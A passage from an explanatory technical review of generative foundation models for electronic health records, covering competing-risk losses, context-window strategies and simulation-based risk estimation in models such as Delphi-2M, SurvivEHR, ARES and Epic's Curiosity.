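1 − e^(−0.05 × 5) = 22.1%

The first disease accounts for 0.02 ÷ 0.05, or 40%, of the total hazard at every moment. Within five years, there is therefore an 8.8% chance that it occurs first and a 13.3% chance that the other disease does.

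Calculated alone, the first disease has a five-year risk of 1 − e^(−0.02 × 5), or 9.5%. If getting the other disease does not change the hazard of this one, the extra 0.7 percentage points are people who get the other disease first and this one afterwards. If the competing event is death, those later diagnoses never happen, and the correct risk is 8.8%.

The difference matters more in old age. With a yearly hazard of 0.02 for a disease and 0.10 for death, 11.6% of patients would get the disease within ten years, but a calculation that ignores death gives 18.1%. MOTOR treats death as censoring, so its hazards lead to the higher figure unless someone adds the risk of death afterwards. Steinberg and colleagues acknowledge that this treatment may not suit every setting.

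### Delphi-2M

Delphi-2M applies the same arithmetic to 1,256 diagnoses and death. For each possible event j, the network outputs the logarithm of a rate λⱼ. The chance that j comes next is λⱼ ÷ λ\*, where λ\* is the sum of all the rates. This is the usual next-token probability, and it depends only on the ratios between rates. Rates of 0.02 and 0.03 give the same 40:60 split as rates of 0.2 and 0.3, even though disease occurs ten times as often at the higher rates.

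The developers therefore add a penalty for the waiting time T until the next event:

loss = −ln(λⱼ ÷ λ\*) − ln λ\* + λ\*T = −ln λⱼ + λ\*T

If the first disease appears after ten years, the loss is 4.4 with the lower pair of rates and 6.6 with the higher pair. The loss now penalizes a model that predicts too much illness during event-free time. The "no event" tokens help by letting the rates change between diagnoses, when they would otherwise stay constant. But the loss has no term for the time between a person's last token and the end of follow-up, so it only partly accounts for censoring.

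The main model in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* has only 2.2 million parameters. It was trained on data from 402,799 UK Biobank participants, with another 100,639 held back for validation. The data contain only first diagnoses, so repeat diagnoses cannot inflate the results. The model also takes sex, body mass index, smoking and alcohol use as inputs.

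| Test | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Next diagnosis, held-out UK participants | 0.76 |
| Same, using only entries at least ten years before the diagnosis | 0.70 |
| Diagnoses in a later year, UK participants | 0.69 |
| Diagnoses in a later year, 1.93 million Danes | 0.67 |

For the first two rows, the researchers compared people of the same sex and similar age, so the model could not raise its score just by predicting more illness for older people. Part of the drop from 0.76 to 0.70 probably comes from losing easy predictions that are of little use as forecasts, since a next diagnosis often just refines one made a few weeks earlier.

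In the last two rows, the patient's history ends a year before the year of prediction begins. Most of the UK participants in that test had contributed earlier records to training. None of the Danish participants had, and their data lacked lifestyle information, so a drop of only 0.02 without refitting is impressive, although both countries are wealthy and have public health systems.

Delphi-2M predicted cardiovascular disease and dementia as well as common clinical scores did, and it predicted death better. It predicted diabetes less well than a single HbA1c reading. It doesn't have access to blood test results, so in a case like Joan's it would lack the most useful number in the record.

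Its developers describe several biases. UK Biobank volunteers are more often white, and on average richer and better educated, than the British population. They also had to be alive to join, mostly between the ages of 40 and 70, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment and too few cases of the deadliest diseases. UK Biobank recorded smoking, alcohol and weight on the day of recruitment, which is also when deaths could first appear in the data. To stop the model from linking these entries to death because of this timing, the developers moved them by a random amount, from 20 years earlier to 40 years later. This probably also makes the model underestimate the real effects of smoking and weight. There is also little data on people over 80, and the developers do not consider the model reliable at those ages.

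The most worrying bias arises because UK Biobank has linked hospital data for only some participants. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, Delphi-2M predicts rates about ten times higher, on average, in people who already have another hospital entry. Part of this difference is real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but part of it reflects whose hospital data reached the database. A good AUROC within UK Biobank cannot distinguish between these two causes.

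### SurvivEHR and the limits of the next event

Gadd and colleagues applied competing risks to primary care by training SurvivEHR on the records of about 23 million patients in England. The model covers 263 possible events: 74 long-term conditions, 81 classes of medication and 108 kinds of test. For each event, it predicts a cumulative incidence curve, which gives the chance that the event will come next and happen by a given time. The 8.8% in the example above is one point on such a curve. A small neural network sets the curve's slope, so the hazard can change over time.

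SurvivEHR does very well at its training task. On average, it ranked the event that came next in its top two out of 263. A ranking by how common events are placed that event in the top 36, and the same network trained with ordinary cross-entropy placed it in the top 80. Gadd and colleagues take this as evidence that ignoring time is harmful. The comparison is hard to trust, though, because a classifier normally learns which events are common very early in training, so one that does worse than a frequency list probably has a problem other than ignoring time.

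The team's five-year risk estimates, made after further training on each task, provide more useful evidence. The table gives the concordance, which is the chance that, of two patients, the model assigns the higher risk to the one who has the event earlier.

| Five-year outcome | SurvivEHR, pre-trained | SurvivEHR, no pre-training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure after type 2 diabetes | 0.824 | 0.816 | 0.772 |
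| Cardiovascular disease after type 2 diabetes | 0.691 | 0.648 | 0.667 |
| Another long-term condition after age 50 | 0.663 | 0.629 | 0.601 |

The other models were given only whether each event had ever occurred, not when. For high blood pressure, SurvivEHR keeps most of its lead without pre-training, so the lead may come mainly from using the full sequence of events. For cardiovascular disease, SurvivEHR needed pre-training to beat the simpler models.

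Without the further training, concordance was only 0.561 for high blood pressure and 0.555 for cardiovascular disease, barely better than guessing. Gadd and colleagues attribute this to the next-event objective. SurvivEHR learns to predict when the next entry of any kind will come, and in general practice that entry is nearly always a test or a prescription. Training a model to predict the time of the next event therefore does not fix the problem of routine entries. Delphi-2M largely avoids the problem by leaving those entries out, and MOTOR avoids it by predicting the time to each code separately.

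Censoring also remains a weak point. Gadd and colleagues criticise earlier generative models for ignoring it, but their own pre-training loss includes only events that happened. They account for censored patients later, when they train the model for each task.

### Predicting the time and the test result together

MOTOR predicts when Joan's next HbA1c test will come but not whether the result will be 6% or 10%. SurvivEHR also predicts the result, but its prediction is the same whether the test is next week or next year. In *One Loss to Rule Them All*, Jing, Jeanselme and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict the time and the result together. Their loss, ORA, is a "marked" time-to-event loss, in which the mark is the number attached to an event.

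For every code, the model fills in a grid of probabilities, with time periods along one side and ranges of values along the other. If Joan's next HbA1c falls in a cell to which the model gave 10%, the penalty is −ln 0.1, or 2.3. If her record ends before another HbA1c test, and the model had given a total probability of 30% to a test by then, the penalty is −ln 0.7, or 0.36. For codes without a number, such as diagnoses, the penalty depends only on the time. Follow-up ends at the last recorded event, so even this loss leaves out any later period without events.

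Jing and colleagues compared three objectives while keeping the tokens and network the same: next-token prediction, MOTOR-style time-to-event prediction, and ORA. They made this comparison with both a transformer and Mamba, a network that carries a running summary of the sequence forward instead of using attention. Each network had about 120 million parameters, and the data came from MIMIC-IV and Columbia University's hospital. The table shows averages of the paper's results for individual tasks, in the order next-token / time only / ORA.

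| Data and network | Yes-or-no outcomes (AUROC) | Time to diagnosis (concordance) | Laboratory values (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, transformer | 0.776 / 0.795 / 0.800 | 0.735 / 0.817 / 0.815 | 0.31 / 0.33 / 0.42 |
| MIMIC-IV, Mamba | 0.782 / 0.780 / 0.785 | 0.748 / 0.789 / 0.790 | 0.37 / 0.35 / 0.44 |
| Columbia, transformer | 0.792 / 0.823 / 0.834 | 0.674 / 0.732 / 0.755 | 0.44 / 0.43 / 0.51 |
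| Columbia, Mamba | 0.774 / 0.824 / 0.832 | 0.672 / 0.737 / 0.751 | 0.42 / 0.50 / 0.56 |

R² is the share of the variation in results that the model explains. ORA beats next-token training in every cell. For the first two kinds of task, most of the improvement usually comes from predicting time. Adding values helps mainly with laboratory results.

ORA's effect differed greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. With the transformer, ORA raised the AUROC for coeliac disease at Columbia from 0.624 to 0.749, and the concordance for time to stroke in MIMIC-IV from 0.702 to 0.890. Readmission prediction improved by less than 0.03 in all four comparisons. With Mamba on MIMIC-IV, ORA did worse than next-token training on some tasks. The score for stroke as a yes-or-no outcome fell from 0.719 to 0.660, the score for time to a diagnosis of fatty liver disease from 0.673 to 0.664, and R²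 for glucose from 0.202 to 0.166. Training a model to predict values as well as time can also make its time predictions worse. The transformer's concordance for time to heart attack in MIMIC-IV was 0.856 when trained on time alone and 0.833 with ORA.

For some laboratory tests, copying the patient's last result works better than any of these models. In MIMIC-IV, copying explained 88% of the variation in creatinine and 91% in platelets, while ORA reached at most 65% and 66%. These values change slowly, and the predictions were only four hours ahead. Binning past results may also have hurt the models. For blood oxygen and glucose in MIMIC-IV, copying the last result was less accurate than guessing the average.

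It is still unclear why time-to-event training helps so much. The model may benefit from learning about time, or from having more targets to learn from. MOTOR and ORA give the network thousands of targets after each event, one for every code, while next-token training gives it one. Jing and colleagues list this denser training signal as an advantage. RAVEN also suggests that the number of targets matters, because it has no hazards and no term for censoring, yet it did better than next-token models after learning to predict many codes at once. Neither the MOTOR comparison nor the ORA comparison included a model with equally many targets and no timing, which would separate the two explanations.

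## Fitting years of history into a limited context window

Attention compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence length. A history of 512 tokens needs about 262,000 comparisons per layer, while one 32 times as long, at 16,384 tokens, needs 268 million, or 1,024 times as many. BEHRT, Med-BERT, CLMBR and MOTOR all had context windows of 512 tokens, as Wornow, Bedi and colleagues (2024) note in *Context Clues*. In the hospital data they used, the average patient had 1,364 events, and a single record can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Developers usually truncate long records, keeping only the most recent tokens that fit.

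### What truncation removes

If Joan's coded record includes time tokens, a 10-token window would begin with the kidney test in December 2021 and leave out her diabetes diagnosis, the metformin and her first two blood sugar results. Without time tokens, the whole record would fit.

Hospital care makes real records much longer. Suppose Joan's five days in hospital added 600 tokens, mostly blood tests, and the next two years added 150. A 512-token window would begin partway through the admission. It would still contain her diabetes code, which the clinic enters at nearly every visit, but would not show that she has had diabetes since 2019. If her kidney results in hospital were poor, the window would not show whether her kidneys were already weak or had suddenly got worse.

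The number of tokens in a patient's record is a poor guide to the number of years it covers. In *How Deep is the Signal?*, the median patient with 30 years of general practice records had only about 1,200 tokens. A few weeks in intensive care can produce far more.

A model that simulates the future also needs room in its window for the events it generates. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of Epic's model with a window of 16,384 tokens, twice the previous length. Many patients' histories had nearly filled the old window, so long forecasts were often cut short. The new version also records vital signs and drug doses, so the same period takes more tokens. YaRN, a method for adapting rotary positions to longer inputs, had worked on smaller models, but on long inputs it made this one omit the tokens that end a visit. The developers got better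 results by keeping the original rotation speeds and continuing training with the longer window.

### Mixing local and global attention

The SickKids models in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* have a window of 32,768 tokens. To make this window computationally practical, most of their layers use local attention, which limits each token to 128 neighbouring tokens. Every third layer uses global attention, which covers the whole history. At full length, a local layer needs about 4 million comparisons and a global layer about 1.07 billion. The local layers therefore add very little computation, and the whole network needs about a third of the comparisons it would need if every layer were global. However, the computation in the global layers still grows with the square of the length.

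Joining codes with their values also leaves room for more history, because it nearly halves the number of tokens.

### Mamba's running state

Mamba, which Jing and colleagues also used to test ORA, is a state-space model. Its running summary of the sequence is a list of numbers, called the state, that it updates after each token. Wornow and colleagues give the basic equations:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ

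yₜ = C xₜ + D uₜ

Here x is the state, u is the incoming token and y is the output. At each step, A determines how much of the old state remains and B adds the new token. The state is the same size after 16,000 tokens as after 16, so doubling the history only doubles the computation.

The disadvantage is that everything the model might need later has to fit in the state. If the state were a single number and A were 0.99, only 0.05% of the contribution from Joan's diabetes diagnosis would remain after the 750 tokens from her admission and the following two years. With A at 0.999, 47% would remain. Mamba makes the rate of forgetting depend on the current token, so it can learn to keep a diagnosis and ignore a routine blood test. But it forgets with each token rather than each day, so unless developers add elapsed time to the input, five busy days in hospital can erase more of the past than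 two quiet years. *HyMaTE* (Mottalib and Phan, 2025) combines Mamba with attention, which can refer back to individual events.

### Learned summaries in EHR2Path

Another option is to compress the older history. In *EHR2Path*, Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict the next hour of a hospital stay from a record written as structured text. An average day takes 1,880 tokens in this format.

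Their program divides the record into sections, such as laboratory results and prescriptions, and adds eight summary tokens to the end of each. The summary tokens can attend to everything before them in the section. During training, the tokens that predict the next hour can attend only to the summary tokens and to each other, so any information about the past has to pass through the summary. A second model then receives the summary tokens in place of the full text. In a short test, the loss was 0.27 with four summary tokens per section, 0.21 with eight and 0.18 with 32.

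The table compares three versions on MIMIC-IV. F1 combines missed events and false alarms in one score, where 1 is best. The first F1 figure weights every event type equally, and the second weights every individual event equally.

| Input | Average history covered (tokens) | Average input (tokens) | F1 for events in the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 24 hours as text | 1,365 | 1,365 | 0.47 / 0.78 |
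| Summary of the full history | 9,823 | 220 | 0.48 / 0.76 |
| Both | 9,823 | 1,414 | 0.43 / 0.78 |

The summary is 45 times shorter than the history it covers, and predictions from it are about as good as predictions from the recent text. But adding it to the recent text did not improve F1, so the older history seems to help little in forecasting the next hour.

The summary made more difference in longer simulations. With both the summary and the text, the model identified 82% of the patients who left intensive care within three days, compared with 46% with the text alone, though it also predicted more discharges that did not happen. For deaths within 24 hours, the model identified none with the summary alone, 8% with the text alone and 16% with both.

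These tests cover hours within hospital stays, and a summary trained to predict the next hour might omit an old heart attack that matters over the next five years. One possible remedy, described in *GLoC-EHR* (2026), is to compress the whole record into a few tokens and also give the model a small selection of individual events.

### Context Clues

*Context Clues*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, tested whether longer windows improve predictions. Wornow and colleagues trained 16 event models, each with about 120 million parameters, on the records of 2.5 million patients. They used four designs:

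- GPT, an older transformer with a separate embedding for each position, and Llama, a newer one with rotary positions, both at 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens.
- Mamba and Hyena, which replaces attention with a learned weighted sum over past inputs, both at 1,024, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens.

As in the SickKids experiment, they fitted a logistic regression to each frozen model's patient summaries, this time for 14 yes-or-no tasks from EHRSHOT. Three tasks concern hospital operations (long stays, readmission and transfer to intensive care), five concern abnormal lab results, and six concern a first diagnosis within a year of discharge.

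Mamba with a 16,384-token context window had the highest average AUROC, 0.807, compared with 0.777 for Stanford's older CLMBR model with a 512-token window. Llama also tended to improve with longer windows. Hyena performed much worse beyond 4,096 tokens, and GPT showed no clear trend. The best Mamba model received only the order of events, and adding time tokens made the results slightly worse.

The average hides large differences between tasks. The table shows the change in AUROC relative to CLMBR for half of them.

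| Task | Positive test labels | Mamba, 1,024 tokens | Mamba, 16,384 tokens (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sodium | 19,274 | +0.014 | +0.070 (0.061 to 0.079) |
| High potassium | 1,554 | +0.003 | +0.030 (0.019 to 0.042) |
| Readmission | 260 | +0.001 | +0.005 (−0.008 to 0.017) |
| High blood pressure | 159 | −0.011 | +0.003 (−0.018 to 0.023) |
| Heart attack | 144 | +0.017 | +0.016 (−0.005 to 0.036) |
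| Pancreatic cancer | 56 | +0.032 | +0.053 (0.024 to 0.087) |
| Coeliac disease | 21 | +0.102 | +0.194 (0.108 to 0.333) |

Only six of the 14 gains are clearly above zero, and four of those are for laboratory results. Coeliac disease accounts for over two-fifths of the average gain, although its 21 positive labels come from 13 patients. With a window of only 512 tokens, Llama improved on CLMBR by even more for this disease (0.227), so most of the coeliac gain probably does not come from longer context.

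On the other 13 tasks, Mamba's average gain over CLMBR was 0.002 with 1,024 tokens, 0.014 with 4,096 or 8,192, and 0.021 with 16,384. Llama's was −0.002 with 512 tokens, 0.011 with 2,048, and 0.006 with 4,096. Longer windows seem to help Mamba, but only by about 0.02, and about a quarter of that comes from the low-sodium task. When Mamba and Llama instead simulated 20 futures per patient for three of the tasks, no version beat CLMBR, and longer windows had mixed effects.

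### Repetitive and irregular records

Wornow and colleagues also measured three ways in which records differ from ordinary text. One is repetition, the share of distinct codes that appear more than once. In the sequence "diabetes, metformin, diabetes, kidney test", one of the three distinct codes repeats. They call this copy-forwarding, although the term usually refers to text pasted from an earlier note.

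They measure irregularity as the standard deviation of the gaps between consecutive events. For the seven coded entries in Joan's table, this is 326 days. Most patients in their data had values between 115 days and 3.2 years.

The third difference is in perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty about the next token as an equivalent number of equally likely options. In ordinary text, perplexity usually falls as a passage goes on, because earlier words help to predict later ones, but in 20,000 patient records it rose. The paper's explanation is that illness becomes more complex with age. However, only patients with long records have a 5,000th token, so part of the rise may come from sicker patients making up more of the sample at later positions. Longer context windows lowered perplexity for Mamba and Llama, especially late in the record.

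For repetition and irregularity, the researchers divided the EHRSHOT patients into quarters and averaged the Brier scores across the 14 tasks.

| Patients | CLMBR, 512 tokens | Mamba, 1,024 tokens | Mamba, 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least repetitive quarter | 0.0647 | 0.0644 | 0.0605 |
| Most repetitive quarter | 0.0805 | 0.0790 | 0.0746 |
| Least irregular quarter | 0.0683 | 0.0693 | 0.0641 |
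| Most irregular quarter | 0.0777 | 0.0764 | 0.0723 |

CLMBR's Brier score is 14% higher for patients with the most irregular records than for those with the least irregular. For Mamba, the difference is 10% with the short window and 13% with the long one. The longer window improved predictions in every group but did not narrow the gap between them, although Wornow and colleagues describe the long-context models as more robust.

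Irregularity itself may not cause the difference, because the Brier score also depends on how common the outcome is. If 5% of patients have an outcome and a model gives everyone a 5% risk, it scores 0.0475. If 6% have it and the model gives everyone 6%, it scores 0.0564, or 19% more. A small difference in outcome rates between the groups could explain the whole 14%.

### How much history is useful

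Later studies suggest that how much history is useful depends heavily on the outcome being predicted. For problems soon after treatment, recent events provide most of the predictive information. Mohammadi, Vahdat and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Data Requirement for Predicting Unplanned Hospital Readmissions*, studied 7,174 patients who had hip or knee surgery. Extending coded data beyond 12 months of history did not improve predictions of 30-day readmission, and notes worked best with three to six months. The data ended in 2016 and most of the models were older types, but the pattern held for both simple and neural methods.

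Dippel, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory-guided discharge stratification for heart failure*, argue for short windows when predicting outcomes in the year after a first hospital diagnosis of heart failure. Among their 42,820 Swedish patients, the median record had only 153 events, so most histories fit within 512 tokens. At this length, Llama did slightly better than Mamba, which needs less computation on long sequences. For predicting death, averaging repeated measurements within each day raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.574 to 0.582. The intervals overlap, but averaging is a simple way to fit more history into the same window.

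Cancer can develop over many years. *How Deep is the Signal?* tested one model on 1,008 people with colorectal cancer and 9,582 similar people without it, all with at least 30 years of registration. The study removed the final year before diagnosis and varied how much earlier history the model received.

| Years of history | Transformer AUROC | Code counts AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.551 | 0.528 |
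| 10 | 0.583 | – |
| 14 | – | 0.589 (peak) |
| 18 | 0.590 (peak) | – |
| 30 | 0.580 | 0.584 |

The scores are low partly because the two groups were matched on age and sex. The gain of 0.040 between 2 and 18 years of history is statistically clear, and 80% of it came within the first ten years. With long histories, the code-count model, which received only the number of times each code appeared, did about as well as the transformer. For this cancer, the older records helped, but the transformer gained little from the exact order and timing of the codes.

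Older events may still be useful despite the plateau after 18 years, because practices recorded far less information in the 1990s. The researchers also trained the transformer only on full histories, which may have put it at a disadvantage with short ones. They slowed the rotation in the rotary position embeddings because, in a simulation with the usual speeds, events 30 years apart matched more strongly than events 20 years apart.

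Other recent results are mixed. In *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* (2026), accuracy on two datasets varied little with the length of the history. The new Curiosity model raised the AUROC for 30-day readmission from 0.772 to 0.799, but it also has four times as many parameters and richer data, so the effect of its longer window is unknown. On EHRSHOT, *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders* found that a count-based model kept improving with longer histories, while text-based models did best with histories of between a week and a year. *ObGynLongBench* (2026) found that general language models can also lose accuracy as charts get longer.

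Old events can be informative even when adding them to recent ones brings little benefit. Delphi-2M, for example, lost only part of its accuracy when it used only entries from at least ten years before a diagnosis. Much of that information may also be in the recent record, because clinics keep re-entering the codes for chronic diseases. This repetition fills up the context window, but it also preserves some of the history when older entries are cut. Facts that appear only once, such as Joan's kidney result from 2021, can still be lost.

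## Predicting by simulating many possible futures

An event model that predicts the next token can also be used to simulate a patient's future. A program uses the model to generate many possible continuations of the record and counts how often an outcome appears. Many of the tests described so far instead fit a separate small classifier for each outcome to the model's summary of the patient. Simulation can answer questions that nobody had in mind when the model was trained, but it takes much more computing per patient and works poorly for rare events.

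### The algorithm

1. Give the model the patient's history, dropping the oldest tokens if it doesn't fit in the context window.
2. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Draw one token at random according to these probabilities.
3. Add the token to the end of the history. If it is a time token, move the simulated clock forward.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the clock passes the horizon, such as one year, or the patient dies.
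5. Return to the real history and repeat the process until there are n simulated futures, or rollouts.
6. Divide the number of rollouts that contain the outcome by n.

Suppose a program runs 100 one-year rollouts from the end of Joan's record in March 2025. If 12 of them contain another admission for heart failure, her estimated risk is 12%. The same rollouts can be used to estimate her risk of dying, or of having both a stroke and an admission within the year. Competing risks need no separate formula, because a rollout in which Joan dies in June cannot contain an admission in September.

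The random draw in step 2 is essential because a model that always picks the likeliest token will never generate an admission if its chance of being next never exceeds 5%, even if those chances add up to a large risk over the year. Redekop, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot medical event prediction using a generative pretrained transformer*, tested this method on records from UCLA Health. Using only the likeliest token at each step, their model identified 9% of the people diagnosed with chronic kidney disease within three months. When they considered the 20 likeliest tokens at each step, it identified 84%, but it also flagged 68% of the people without the disease. For heart failure, the same change raised the true positive rate from 6% to 54% and the false positive rate from 0.2% to 10%. Neither version produces a probability that a doctor could use.

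The simulated clock in step 3 is approximate, because most time tokens cover a range. Curiosity, Epic's event model, uses the geometric midpoint of the range, so a "3–6 months" token moves the clock forward by √(3 × 6), or about 4.2 months.

Step 4 can also fail. In most of its tests, Curiosity could generate at most 2,000 tokens per rollout, and a very sick patient's rollout can reach that limit before the year is over. Curiosity's general formula leaves out a rollout that stops early, unless the outcome has already appeared. If 6 of 60 rollouts contain the outcome, 44 reach the horizon without it and 10 stop early without it, the estimate is 6 ÷ 50, or 12%. This rule tends to overstate risk, since a rollout that stops early can count as a case but never as a non-case. However, the rollouts that run out of tokens are those with the most frequent events, so leaving them out may remove some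 of the futures in which the patient is sickest.

### ETHOS and ARES

ETHOS used this method on hospital records from MIMIC-IV. Its successor, the Adaptive Risk Estimation System (ARES), repeats the simulation as new entries arrive, updating the patient's estimated risk during a hospital stay. *Foundation model of electronic medical records for adaptive risk estimation* reports a test that simulated 100 futures for each patient from the moment of admission. About 1.9% of the patients died in hospital, 15.4% entered intensive care and 9.0% had an unusually long stay. ARES predicted each of these outcomes with a higher AUROC than gradient boosting trained on summaries of the record over several time windows.

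ARES also did better at predicting whether a patient would have at least one of the three outcomes. 20.4% of patients did, which is less than the sum of the three separate figures because some patients had more than one. Separate models would need an extra calculation to account for this overlap, while simulation only requires counting the rollouts that contain any of the three.

The program can start rollouts from earlier points in the record to show how a risk developed. For one patient who later died, the combined risk rose from 41% to 56% when an order for a blood lactate test appeared, then fell back when the result came in. Doctors tend to order this test when they are worried, so the order was a warning. Later, a code for inserting a breathing tube raised the risk of intensive care to nearly 100%. The paper acknowledges that such a jump comes too late to be useful, because by then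 the staff already know how sick the patient is.

ARES draws a 95% confidence interval around each risk. For 12 events in 100 rollouts, the interval is roughly 6% to 18%. Even zero events in 100 rollouts is compatible with a risk of up to about 3%, which is above the average risk of death in this hospital. ARES then sorts the risks into five levels, each 20 percentage points wide. These levels are too wide for rare outcomes, since a patient with a 15% risk of death would be in the lowest level despite having eight times the average risk.

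The ARES team tested the system on data from one hospital and has not formally tested it with clinicians. A 2026 study protocol, *Evaluation and Comparison of Latent Health Risk Prediction Models for Clinical Triage*, describes an experiment in which participants will see each patient's ETHOS-ARES score and a graph of how the score has changed. The protocol treats the score as a measure of how ill the patient is, and notes that users cannot directly inspect the reasoning behind it.

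### How Epic trained Curiosity

Waxler and colleagues first published Curiosity under the name CoMET, short for Cosmos Medical Event Transformer. They selected adults with at least two in-person visits within two years of each other between 2012 and April 2025. This left 118 million patients, 115 billion medical events and 151 billion tokens. They trained on 90% of the patients and kept the rest for testing. The figure of more than 300 million patients that Epic (2026) gives for Curiosity's training data is the size of the whole Cosmos database.

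The average patient's record contains 1,278 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 7,105. The vocabulary covers diagnoses, laboratory results, drug orders, procedures, visits and demographic details, but not written notes.

Before training the main models, the researchers measured how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. They trained ten sizes of model, from 2 million to 1 billion parameters, at four fixed budgets. If a model is too small, it cannot learn everything in the data. If it is too large, the budget runs out before it has seen enough tokens. The lowest loss therefore falls somewhere in between, and the best number of parameters N and of training tokens D grew with the computing budget C as follows:

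N ∝ C^0.520

D ∝ C^0.512

With ten times the computing, the best model has about 3.3 times as many parameters and trains on about 3.3 times as many tokens. This is close to the scaling found for ordinary text, where the best number of parameters grows as computing to the power 0.49 and the number of tokens as computing to the power 0.51. But the best ratio was about 1,000 tokens per parameter, far higher than for text, possibly because so many medical tokens repeat earlier ones. At that ratio, a model with 1 billion parameters needs a trillion tokens, more than seven times the number in the training set.

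The final models had 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters, and their AUROCs for 30-day readmission were 0.706, 0.723 and 0.770, respectively. On most tasks, accuracy was still improving as the training loss fell, so larger models would probably do better.

### Curiosity against task-specific models

Waxler and colleagues evaluated Curiosity on 78 tasks. For 66 of these tasks, they also trained separate models on up to 5 million patient histories per task. The table compares the best of these models with the largest Curiosity model, using AUROC for yes-or-no outcomes and average error for numeric ones.

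| Tasks | Curiosity better | Equal | Curiosity worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes after a drug order for type 2 diabetes | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Outcomes after a drug order for high blood pressure | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Outcomes after a drug order for hyperlipidaemia (high blood fats) | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Acute episode of a chronic disease within two years | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| First diagnosis of a disease within two years | 1 | 0 | 5 |
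| Telling similar diseases apart | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of visits, length of stay and readmission | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 42 | 2 | 22 |

In the other 12 tasks, Curiosity predicted events during a single visit and was compared only with a list of the patient's earlier events. Epic says that Curiosity outperformed models designed for each task in a majority of the 78 cases. The table supports this, but 18 of the wins were on telling similar diseases apart, where the task-specific models had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.61, which is close to guessing. The researchers had trained those models on patients with all kinds of diagnoses, then tested them on patients who all had liver, bile duct or pancreas diseases, or who all had rheumatic diseases. Without these 18 tasks, Curiosity won 24, tied 2 and lost 22.

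Some of the individual differences are large in both directions.

| Outcome | Task-specific AUROC | Curiosity AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.717 | 0.770 |
| Worsening of existing heart failure within two years | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| Kidney disease, stage 2 to 3 within a year, with high blood pressure | 0.707 | 0.771 |
| Heart attack within a year, with hyperlipidaemia | 0.855 | 0.809 |
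| Stroke within three years, with hyperlipidaemia | 0.879 | 0.837 |
| First heart attack within two years | 0.852 | 0.801 |
| First dementia diagnosis within two years | 0.933 | 0.921 |

A roughly even record is still impressive for a model with no training on any of these tasks. A hospital could use one model instead of dozens. However, most of the competitors were gradient boosting models that received only token counts, without order or dates. The researchers also trained transformers on the full sequence for some tasks, but these were generally no better than gradient boosting.

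Curiosity was also worse at predicting exact laboratory values. For patients with type 2 diabetes, like Joan, its HbA1c predictions three months ahead were off by 1.21 percentage points on average, compared with 1.05 for a task-specific model. Waxler and colleagues attribute this to binning, since Curiosity generates only a bin and the program then picks a random value within it.

The tests on similar diseases give a rough idea of how early Curiosity can detect a disease. At the start of the visit where doctors first recorded pancreatic cancer, Curiosity's AUROC for it was 0.818. For most of the 18 diseases, it had given more than a quarter of the patients at least a 10% risk weeks earlier. But some of those patients were probably already being tested for the disease, and Waxler and colleagues could not tell how often Curiosity's predictions reflected the doctors' suspicion.

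They list several other limits. The outcomes are diagnosis codes, which do not always match what happened to the patient. Care outside the participating health systems is missing. The test patients' records cover the same years as the training data. The rollouts also cannot show what a treatment would do. If a doctor added an insulin prescription to Joan's record and reran the simulation, the rollouts would resemble the futures of patients who were prescribed insulin, and those patients often had worse diabetes to begin with.

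### The limits of counting

Curiosity had a lower AUROC than the task-specific models for five of the six first diagnoses, but a higher area under the precision-recall curve for all six. That measure depends mostly on the patients with the highest predicted risks. For a first heart attack, Curiosity scored 0.092 and the task-specific model 0.063. Fewer than 1.5% of patients developed each disease, and Curiosity used only 60 rollouts per patient, so many patients probably had no events in any rollout. Curiosity could then identify some high-risk patients but could not rank the many tied at zero. Waxler and colleagues suspect that more rollouts would have helped, and accuracy on these tasks depended strongly on the number of rollouts.

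With 100 rollouts, the estimate can only be a multiple of 1%. If a patient's risk is 1 in 1,000, the chance that no rollout contains the event is

0.999^100 = 90.5%

*Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (Solo, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) compares this patient with one whose risk is a tenth as high, 1 in 10,000. With 100 rollouts each, the first patient gets a higher estimate only 9.4% of the time. Nearly all the other cases are ties at zero. Breaking ties at random would put the first patient ahead about 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

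Adding rollouts makes a risk estimate more precise, but slowly. The standard error of a risk p estimated by counting outcomes across n rollouts is √(p(1 − p)/n), so estimating a risk of 1 in 1,000 with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 100,000 rollouts. Even 100 can take a lot of computing time. When Solo and colleagues reran ARES to predict deaths in hospital, they estimated that the original code would need more than 1,500 hours on an A100, a powerful data-centre chip. They reduced this to about 165 hours by storing intermediate results instead of recomputing them for every token.

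### SCOPE and REACH

Counting discards useful information, because the model computes a probability for the outcome token at every step, even when the random draw picks another token. Solo and colleagues developed two estimators that use these probabilities. In both, p₁ is the probability of the outcome at the first step, p₂ at the second step, and so on.

SCOPE (Sum of Conditional Outcome Probability Estimates) uses ordinary rollouts and adds the probabilities up:

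SCOPE = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T

The sum stops at step T, when the outcome appears or the rollout ends. The count for one rollout is also a sum, with one term per step that is 1 if the outcome first appears at that step and 0 otherwise. Given everything simulated before a step, the average value of its term is the probability of the outcome at that step. SCOPE replaces each term with this average, so the expected total stays the same.

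REACH (Risk Estimation from Anticipated Conditional Hazards) prevents the outcome from happening. At each step, the program records the outcome's probability pₜ, sets it to zero for the draw, and divides the other probabilities by 1 − pₜ so that they again add up to one. The estimate is then

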